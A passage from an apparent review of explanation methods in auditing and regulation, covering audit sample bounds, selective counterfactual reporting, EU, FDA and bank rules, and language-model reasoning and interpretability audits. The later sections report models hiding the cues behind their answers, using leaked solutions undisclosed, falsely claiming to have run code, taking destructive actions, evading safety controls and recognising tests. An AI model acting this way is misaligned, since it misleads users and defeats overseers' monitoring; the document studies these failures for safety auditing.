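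The aeroplane padding is a rare documented case of an explanation method missing a wrong cue, and the researchers found it only because they tried a second method. The published successes also tend to involve cues that are easy to recognise once someone points them out, such as a tag or a letter on an X-ray. Researchers can count misses and false alarms in experiments with planted flaws, but those flaws may not resemble the ones in real models.

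To estimate a detection rate for real models, researchers would need to judge each model in a series from its explanations alone, record the verdict, and only then run intervention and external tests. They would also need to publish every result, including those for models that turned out to be sound.

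## Explanations given to outside auditors and regulators

Developers who examine their own model usually want to find its flaws. A company that explains its model to an outside auditor or a regulator also wants approval. It controls both the model and the method that produces the explanations, so it can make the explanations look acceptable even if the model is not. Their value to an auditor therefore depends on how much the auditor can verify without trusting the company.

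### Checking explanations against outputs

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees only individual cases. In their example, a company uses a model to screen job applications, and a group of applicants, or an organisation acting for them, pools the decisions and explanations each person received. The auditor cannot look inside the model or submit invented applications.

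In this framework, a local explanation consists of a region $R_x$ around the input $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ inside that region. For the anchor "applicants with a degree and five years' experience get an interview", the region is everyone who meets both conditions, and the classifier always outputs "interview". For LIME and gradient methods, the classifier is a linear formula and the region is only implied. SHAP scores don't correspond to any particular region, so the results below don't cover them.

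The local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the simple classifier and the model disagree:

$$L(E,f,x) = \Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\left[g_x(x')\neq f(x') \mid x'\in R_x\right]$$

Here $E$ is the explanation method and $\mu$ is the distribution of cases. If 1,000 applicants meet the anchor's conditions and the model rejects 80 of them, the local loss is 8%. The auditor then chooses a threshold $\gamma$ and calculates the explainability loss, which is the share of all cases whose explanation has a local loss at or above the threshold:

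$$L_\gamma(E,f) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[L(E,f,x)\ge\gamma\right]$$

With a threshold of 5%, the anchor above fails. If 300 of every 10,000 explanations fail, the explainability loss is 3%.

A low loss means little unless the regions are reasonably large. A region that contains only the applicant has a loss of zero, but its explanation adds nothing to the decision itself. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore also measure locality, the share of the data in the smallest region:

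$$\lambda = \inf_{x}\ \Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\left[x'\in R_x\right]$$

### How many cases an audit needs

The number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the data in the region an explanation covers. If that share is one millionth, the auditor should expect to draw about a million cases before another falls in the region. Until then, the auditor's only evidence about the explanation is the case it came with.

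Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this with a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound holds for any auditing method. There is always some model, with explanations as simple as anchors, for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases $n$ satisfies

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The upper bound comes from an auditor who splits the cases into two parts and uses one part to check the explanations in the other. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this auditor succeeds with

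$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\epsilon_1$ is the tolerance on the threshold and $\epsilon_2$ the tolerance on the final estimate. Suppose the auditor only wants to distinguish explanations with a local loss below 5% from those with a loss above 15%, so that $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $\epsilon_1$ is 0.5. The second term is then $400/\lambda$. That is 40,000 cases if every region holds at least 1% of the data, and 400 million if the smallest holds a millionth.

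The lower bound is useful for showing how fast the required number of audit cases grows, but not for estimating the number itself. For a locality of one millionth and a tolerance of 1%, the constants in the proof give a bound that rules out only audits of up to about 130 cases.

The number of cases an auditor needs also depends on what the auditor measures. Among $n$ cases, about $n^2\lambda$ pairs should have the second case inside the first one's region, if the regions are all about the same size. With a locality $\lambda$ of one millionth, 10,000 cases should give about 100 such pairs. The share of mismatches among these pairs estimates the average local loss, so an auditor could detect explanations that are wrong almost everywhere without collecting millions of cases.

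Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg decided against the average because it does not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. To find the few terrible ones, an auditor needs several cases in the same region. In the models built for the proof, an auditor who sees fewer than a certain number of cases per region learns nothing about which explanations are bad.

Regions can be far smaller than one millionth when the data have many features. In an artificial example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. If an explanation of a point on the outer sphere uses a round region and a linear formula, either it is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or the region holds at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is one part in 1.6 million with 14 features and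 one part in 69 trillion with 30. If all regions were as small as the 30-feature limit, an auditor would need about 8 million cases to expect one useful pair.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg infer that for photographs, which have tens of thousands of pixels, each LIME or SmoothGrad explanation applies only to an extremely small region of inputs, because a formula fitted to one photograph would hardly predict the model's output for another. They did not measure the size of these regions. They consider anchors auditable for tables with few columns, where the method looks for rules that cover many cases.

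These bounds apply to an auditor who receives randomly drawn cases. An auditor who can also submit invented cases could place as many as they like inside a region. Passing the audit would not make the explanations trustworthy, since an explanation can match the model near the case it explains and mislead in some other way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access to the model.

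### Savings from honest explanations

Explanations are much more useful to an auditor who can choose the inputs and trust the answers. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study how many queries such an auditor needs to find out whether changing one feature, such as sex, ever changes a model's output when all other features stay the same.

The simplest way for an auditor to check whether a model's output depends on a particular feature is an intervention test, which compares the model's outputs on randomly chosen pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the output in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair. The test works for any kind of model and uses no explanations.

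For a linear model, one counterfactual explanation can replace all those pairs. Suppose a lender approves applicants if twice their income plus their years in work comes to at least 13, in suitable units. An applicant with an income of 3 and 2 years in work scores 8. The nearest input that reaches 13 has an income of 5 and 3 years in work, with sex unchanged. The changes, +2 and +1, are proportional to the model's weights, so sex, which did not change, must have a weight of zero.

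This result requires the auditor to know that the model is linear. It also assumes every feature can take any numerical value, but a real counterfactual can't change a yes-or-no entry by a fraction.

Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, which reach an output by checking a series of conditions. The explanation is the list of conditions checked for that input. The table gives the average number of queries over 1,000 runs for some of their trees.

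| Data and maximum depth of tree | With explanations | Random pairs, no explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Income, 9 questions | 11 | 248 |
| Income, 15 questions | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, 7 questions | 2 | 17 |
| Credit default, 15 questions | 54 | 905 |

The auditor stops when sex appears as a feature in an explanation. This shows that the tree splits on sex, but not that sex ever affects the output, because both branches may lead to the same output. To confirm an effect, the auditor would still have to run the tree on a pair of inputs.

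These savings may not carry over to explanations of neural networks. A decision path is always faithful because it is the tree's actual calculation, whereas a heat map may not be. Anchors, which are a kind of approximation, provide no more information than the model's outputs in the worst case, but typical anchors more than halved the number of queries needed for a linear model of the income data.

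All these results assume that the provider is honest. Yadav and colleagues point out that if the outputs and explanations both come from a model other than the deployed one, no query can reveal the substitution. They suggest that the provider could give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

An auditor can detect when only the explanations are false, but checking them may take more cases than auditing without them. Confirming an anchor's stated precision to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 cases by the bound that Yadav and colleagues use, while the 300 random pairs would be enough to detect a feature that changes 1% of outputs. They therefore recommend auditing without anchors when the provider is likely to lie.

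### Selective reporting

A provider can also mislead an auditor with explanations that are all true. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender who rejects a woman's application and tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years in work. She would also have been accepted if she had been a man. The lender's stated policy is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, which is the one about her sex, but it reported the one about income and work.

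One study tested whether an auditor could detect a provider avoiding certain explanations, using census records and a random forest that predicts income. The explanations came from DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, which are changes to a person's record that would change the model's prediction. The simulated provider avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had the code, the model and the stated policy, and could rerun everything.

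When the provider claimed to report the explanation with the smallest overall change, the auditor found unreported explanations with smaller changes. When the provider instead claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changed features, many explanations tied, so the first ten cases were all consistent with that policy, but eight of the first 100 were not. At that rate, ten randomly chosen cases would all be consistent with the policy about 43% of the time, and an auditor would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding a discrepancy.

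Detection is harder when the auditor does not know the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 cases. In 25 of the pairs, the provider that avoided the sensitive features reported explanations with fewer changes than the provider that did not. An auditor therefore could not reliably identify the provider avoiding those features by measuring the quality of the explanations. Hinns and colleagues also prove that detection is impossible when the auditor has only the explanations and there is no limit on what the model or the search method might be.

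Rerunning the provider's code shows that the stated procedure could have produced an explanation, but not whether the provider tried other procedures without reporting the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators in each field, such as banking, set the procedure in advance, including the random seeds.

The experiment used only one dataset, and the program stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so its results vary a lot between runs. A more exhaustive search would leave a provider less choice over which counterfactual to report. An auditor who can run the model could use an intervention test, changing "female" to "male" in every record. This shows whether the decisions depend on sex, whatever the lender chose to report, though the auditor should repeat the test for features such as marital status that may stand in for sex.

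### What each level of access allows

The table compares what an auditor can learn with different kinds of access.

| What the auditor has | What they can establish | What they still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for a random set of cases, with the correct answers | Error rates, overall and for each recorded group | Why the model makes errors |
| Outputs for inputs that the auditor chooses | How often changing a suspected feature changes the output | Whether the model relies on a cue that nobody thought to test |
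| Outputs with explanations from a trusted provider | The same facts, sometimes with far fewer queries, plus new cues to test | Whether a suggested cue matters, until they test it |
| Outputs with explanations from an untrusted provider | Whether the explanations contradict the outputs, if the regions are large enough | Whether the provider withheld other explanations |
| The model, its code and its training data | The results of any test they have time to run, and which spurious signals the training data contain | Performance on data from elsewhere, unless they also have such data |

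An auditor benefits more from choosing the model's inputs than from receiving explanations, because the auditor can then run intervention tests that don't depend on the provider's account. Explanations from an untrusted provider can still suggest cues worth testing. But an auditor who has time for 20 tests and bases all of them on those explanations will test only what the provider chose to show.

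Full access solves most of these problems, but companies resist it because their models are trade secrets. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave open how much access would be enough. Yadav and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a company might be able to prove facts about its model while keeping the model secret.

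### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the outputs and use them properly. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, watching for the tendency to rely on them too much, and overriding them. Explanations under these two articles serve the user, mainly by helping them vet predictions. Neither article prescribes a particular explanation method.

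Under the Act, a persuasive explanation can't make up for poor performance, because Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly on the grounds that technical standards were late. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

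For most of the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the system's provider assesses whether it meets the Act's requirements. Among the uses with the December 2027 date, the regulation's list of specialisms for outside assessors covers only biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition.

The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order inspections of the companies it supervises directly, demand information from them, and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company cooperates. Penalties can deter lying only if the office can find out that an answer was misleading.

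Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act (2024), people affected by a decision have their own right to ask the deployer what part a high-risk system played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This explanation covers the organisation's decision as well as the model's output, so a list of feature scores would probably not be enough.

The 2026 regulation did not postpone the right in Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it may have little practical effect before then. The exemption for systems already in use may limit it further.

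### The right to an explanation in C-203/22

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already provides it for fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

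A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it supplied, including her score, indicated that her credit was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false, and asked whether the law entitled her to check it.

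An expert appointed by that court said the agency would have to disclose the personal data it used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert added the scores that the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after hers, so that the explanation could be checked against them, much like the pooled cases in the auditing framework.

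The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. An invented explanation would not satisfy this right. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough.

These requirements conflict because the customer needs a short account that she can understand and use to contest the decision, while an expert who wants to verify that account needs the details it leaves out. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, describes a procedure that could meet both needs. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. An independent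 body would then have the details, although its stated task is to balance the interests rather than to test the explanation.

The press release also suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result. Such counterfactual explanations are easy to understand and help people contest decisions, but Hinns and colleagues found that they are also easy to report selectively. If the authority can run the scoring system, it could check for selective reporting by changing sensitive features itself.

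The ruling is about explaining a decision, so it requires no evidence of the scoring system's overall accuracy. A company could explain a refusal truthfully and clearly even if its model predicted defaults badly.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including those that use AI. Its non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends what a company should include in its application. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, this includes a description of the device, validation of its performance and a plan for managing its risks. The firm also notes that the FDA encourages clear labelling that explains how the AI works, what its limits are and how to use it.

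The explanation on the label is for the user, while the approver relies mainly on performance validation. The label describes the device in general and is not a post hoc explanation of one patient's result. The draft also has appendices on usability evaluation and on model cards, which are short summaries of a model and its performance. Usability evaluation could test whether any case-by-case explanations the device displays help clinicians catch its errors. Explanations have not reliably done this in trials.

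Companies may also want to update a model after approval. The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) covers changes that a company plans in advance. The plan describes the changes, the method for testing them and their likely effects, so that the FDA can authorise them together with the device. If the application included feature scores, the company would have to recompute them after any update that involves retraining.

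### Banks' models in the United States

US bank regulators mention explanations more directly as evidence about a whole model. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance describes how banks should validate the models they use for purposes such as lending, generally before first use.

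Validation has three parts. The first is a review of conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions and data. A reviewer can assess the underlying theory of some models, but for others the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. The second part compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. The third is monitoring after the model goes into use, since customers and markets change. The guidance also recommends testing during development, including on data from a later period than the training data.

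The explanations here serve the approver, who is usually someone inside the bank. They are optional and only supplement evidence of performance. To address the conflict of interest when developers explain their own model, the guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough authority to force changes.

A bank that buys a model is in much the same position as an outside auditor, because the seller may withhold the code, data or method. Under the guidance, the bank should still understand the model's design and the data behind it, and compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. The bank can make that comparison without the seller's explanations, although for loans it may have to wait years to learn who repaid.

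The guidance is not enforceable, so supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they may still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems.

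## Explanations in the release of language models

The US guidance on bank models excludes generative AI, for which both prediction vetting and model vetting are harder. A credit model returns one number per applicant, which the bank can later compare with repayments. A language model may draft a contract in one conversation and edit a company's software in the next, so no single test set represents its use. Prediction vetting then means deciding whether to act on text that may contain dozens of claims. Model vetting has to cover conduct as well as accuracy, for example whether the model misreports its work or gets around restrictions.

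Language models can also write reasons for their own answers. Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought before answering. Unlike a heat map, this text can affect the answer, because the model processes it while writing the rest. That is some reason to expect the chain of thought to be faithful, but it may still leave out a factor that changed the answer. Developers can also inspect the numbers a model computes between input and output.

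### Planting a hint and reading the reasons

Researchers test written reasons much as they test heat maps, by planting a cue whose effect they can measure. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it.
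3. If the answer changes to the one in the hint, count the hint as having influenced the model.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Young, the study found that when models used a hint to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length did not indicate completeness. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

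Young's own rates are higher, averaging 69.7% and ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The higher rates don't show that models have improved, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in this study. Young suggests that the difference from the earlier 39% comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

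The choice of judge also matters. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The alternative was a two-stage procedure that accepted any chain of thought containing certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to three other language models.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Rate with Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate with the two-stage procedure |
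|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor hint. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge often found no sign that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A reader could easily mistake such a chain of thought for an independent argument that happens to agree with an expert.

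The lowest rate, 35.5% in the table's first row, may be too low. Young also moved the wrong answer to the first position without adding any text, and only 186 of 5,976 answers changed to it. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row were also due to chance, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the rate for the rest would be about 50%.

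Users often see only the final answer, which is less likely to mention the hint than the chain of thought is. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Brevity could explain much of this gap, which Young describes as suppression, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

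Planted hints are artificial, and models might explain their answers to ordinary questions more faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested this on standard benchmarks without planted hints. One sign of unfaithfulness was a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

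### Written reasons in the newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chains of thought were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests that informed its release. OpenAI had a second language model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted change had influenced its answer.

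Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out the evidence the reader needed. The gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, but it remained in two sets of tasks, including one on health queries and patients' opinions. In the health tasks, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers in those tasks mentioned the planted change more often than its predecessor's did, so reasoning and answers can change in opposite directions between models.

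This kind of shift is hard to detect in any single answer. Suppose a patient's opinion raises the share of runs that recommend a certain drug from 50% to 70%. Of the 70 recommendations in 100 runs, about 50 would have occurred anyway. An explanation that gives only medical reasons may be complete for those 50 but omit the deciding factor in the other 20. Readers can't tell the two groups apart from the text, but running the question many times with and without the opinion shows the overall effect.

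Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a more natural version of the hint test. The model was given coding tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. The code may still have worked, but a user who read the final message would have misunderstood how the model arrived at the code.

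### What a stated reason supports

A model's reasoning is more informative when it mentions an improper cue than when it mentions none. If the model writes that it took an answer from a leaked key, the user has good grounds to distrust the answer. If the reasoning mentions no improper cue, how much that should reassure the user depends on the faithfulness rate. Suppose 20% of a model's answers depend on an improper cue, and its reasoning never mentions such a cue falsely. The table shows how likely an answer is to depend on an improper cue when the reasoning mentions none.

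| Faithfulness rate | Chance that an answer with no admission depends on an improper cue |
|---|---|
| 25% | 16% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 90% | 2% |

At the disclosure rate measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, an explanation that doesn't mention a cue would reduce the risk that the model used it only from 20% to 16%. That rate was measured with planted hints, so it may not apply to the cue in question.

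An explanation that doesn't reflect how a language model reached its answer can still help a user decide whether to accept that answer, provided the user can check the explanation, for example by following a proof or testing code. Without such a check, a well-written argument may persuade the user even when the answer is wrong, as happened when lay people followed wrong skin-cancer predictions. A user who suspects that the model is just agreeing with them can test this by asking again in a new conversation without giving an opinion.

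Developers vetting a whole model can use less faithful reasoning because they can read so much of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks and its reasoning reveals this 70% of the time. Reading about 430 randomly chosen chains of thought then gives a 95% chance of detecting the misbehavior at least once. If the reasoning reveals it only 2% of the time, about 15,000 chains are needed, which is still feasible when another language model reads them.

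### Finding and changing an internal feature

Internal inspection does not depend on what the model writes. A common method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler parts:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the list of numbers, $h$, that one layer computes for each word or part of a word.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild each list from a few patterns, called features, out of a large dictionary:

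$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time.

3. Collect the passages in which a feature is strongest, and have a person or a language model write a label for what they have in common.
4. Run the model again while adding or subtracting the pattern, which replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha d_i$, and see whether its behaviour changes.

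*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, reports that the labels for features in Claude Mythos Preview included "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". These labels could be plausible without being faithful. For example, a feature labelled "security bypass" might respond to any discussion of passwords. The last step in Anthropic's methods, called steering, is a test that intervenes inside the model.

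Researchers can also steer a model without a dictionary by recording its activity on pairs of contrasting prompts and using the average difference between them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built an "honesty" pattern from honest and dishonest responses. Models steered with it often confessed to faults they did not have. Steering can therefore show that a pattern affects behaviour without showing that its label is right.

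Newer tools turn a language model's internal activity directly into sentences. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder takes the model's activations at one point in a text and writes a description of them. The description is easier to read than a list of features, but it is another model's output and needs the same checks.

### Audits of models with a hidden behaviour

Researchers have tested whether such tools help a reviewer by training flawed models and asking others to find the flaw. In the 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting faults in how its training scores it) and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them detected it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

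This shows that an audit can succeed against a model trained to conceal its flaw. But four teams are too few to estimate a success rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%), and all four examined the same model. Not all of their success counts as evidence for internal inspection, because the study also introduced a method that needs only text. With this method, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal what it has learned to conceal in replies.

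AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale with an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a hidden preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

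| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Internal tools never matched the best text-based tools. On the easiest group of models, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone. On the hardest models to audit, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

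Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. With models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat and 8 of 16 using the autoencoder, though two of the text-based tools each led to success in 15 of 16. In another case, involving a model that cheats on coding tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator did not work out what they meant. People in the heat-map studies had similar trouble judging a model from an odd explanation.

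These results are the main published reason to doubt that internal inspection adds much to a good set of prompts. *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about finding differences between two models. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's internal activity before and after further training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

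AuditBench also doesn't show that internal activity contains less information than text. Most of its internal tools read the model's activity on 50 generic prompts, while the best text-based tools generated many varied prompts to test the investigator's current suspicion. Without those prompts, the text-based tools did no better than chat, so the variety of prompts may explain most of their advantage. A fairer comparison would apply the internal tools to the same prompts.

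Auditors who rely on text alone may also fail against a more capable model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without internal access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. But the AuditBench models may be unusually easy to audit with internal tools, because narrow training leaves a small, readable trace in them.

Like the husky trial, AuditBench included no sound models, so it doesn't show how often the same tools would raise a false alarm.

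### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic has used evidence from inside its models in its release assessments throughout 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, researchers looked for internal signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the researchers then suppressed those signs to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

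Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that, in behavioural tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. According to Anthropic, analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". This analysis adds evidence about the cause of the behaviour, which matters for choosing a remedy, since clearer rules may not help if the model already represents an action as forbidden. Anthropic still rated the risk from the model's alignment (how well its conduct matches its developers' intentions) as very low.

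In September, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1 using a procedure it had also applied to Claude Opus 5, whose *System Card* (2026) came out in July. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside sentences from the natural language autoencoder and looked for places where the internal description differed from what the model wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

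In one coding conversation, for example, Mythos 5.1 could not run code but wrote that one version of a game-playing program "wins decisively" in its runs. The autoencoder's description of the model's internal state at that point was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript alone proves that the claim was false. The description adds evidence that the model was not simply confused, but Anthropic does not report testing whether changing the internal state would remove the false claim.

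Other findings included internal signs that the model had left out a caveat it represented as important, or had chosen a harmful action before writing out reasons for and against it. Anthropic concluded that these findings were consistent with earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment.

The procedure could support only a limited conclusion. It covered transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it was better suited to explaining known problems than to finding flaws in conversations that looked normal. The internal readings also came from an early version of the model. Further training can change a model's internal activity and feature scores, so the readings may not describe the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic announced the next upgrade in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and would have to collect such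 evidence again for it.

Behavioural evidence was much broader. An automated audit included about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1, and monitoring of its use inside Anthropic found rare attempts to get around safety controls. The company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. It attributed the change to recent incidents during cybersecurity tests, not to anything in the internal readings.

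OpenAI relied on behavioural tests even more clearly when it released GPT-6 Astra two days later. It acknowledged that the model's reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but was confident in the release because Astra respected restrictions more often than its predecessor. These are some of the results at the highest reasoning setting:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
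| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a system outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training was complete, so the model could not have been trained on them. OpenAI also had Astra and its predecessor redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks, and found 34 serious problems with Astra and 73 with its predecessor. This comparison is weaker than the tests in the table because OpenAI judged misconduct from the chain of thought, so the count could fall if the reasoning revealed less, even if conduct stayed the same. But the serious cases involved visible actions, such as using a credential without permission, so less revealing reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

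The card does not use internal inspection as evidence for the release. OpenAI lists monitoring of internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating. It also states that, beyond some limit, it will not accept further loss of monitorability without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Models that recognise a test

The strongest argument for internal evidence is that behavioural tests may mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

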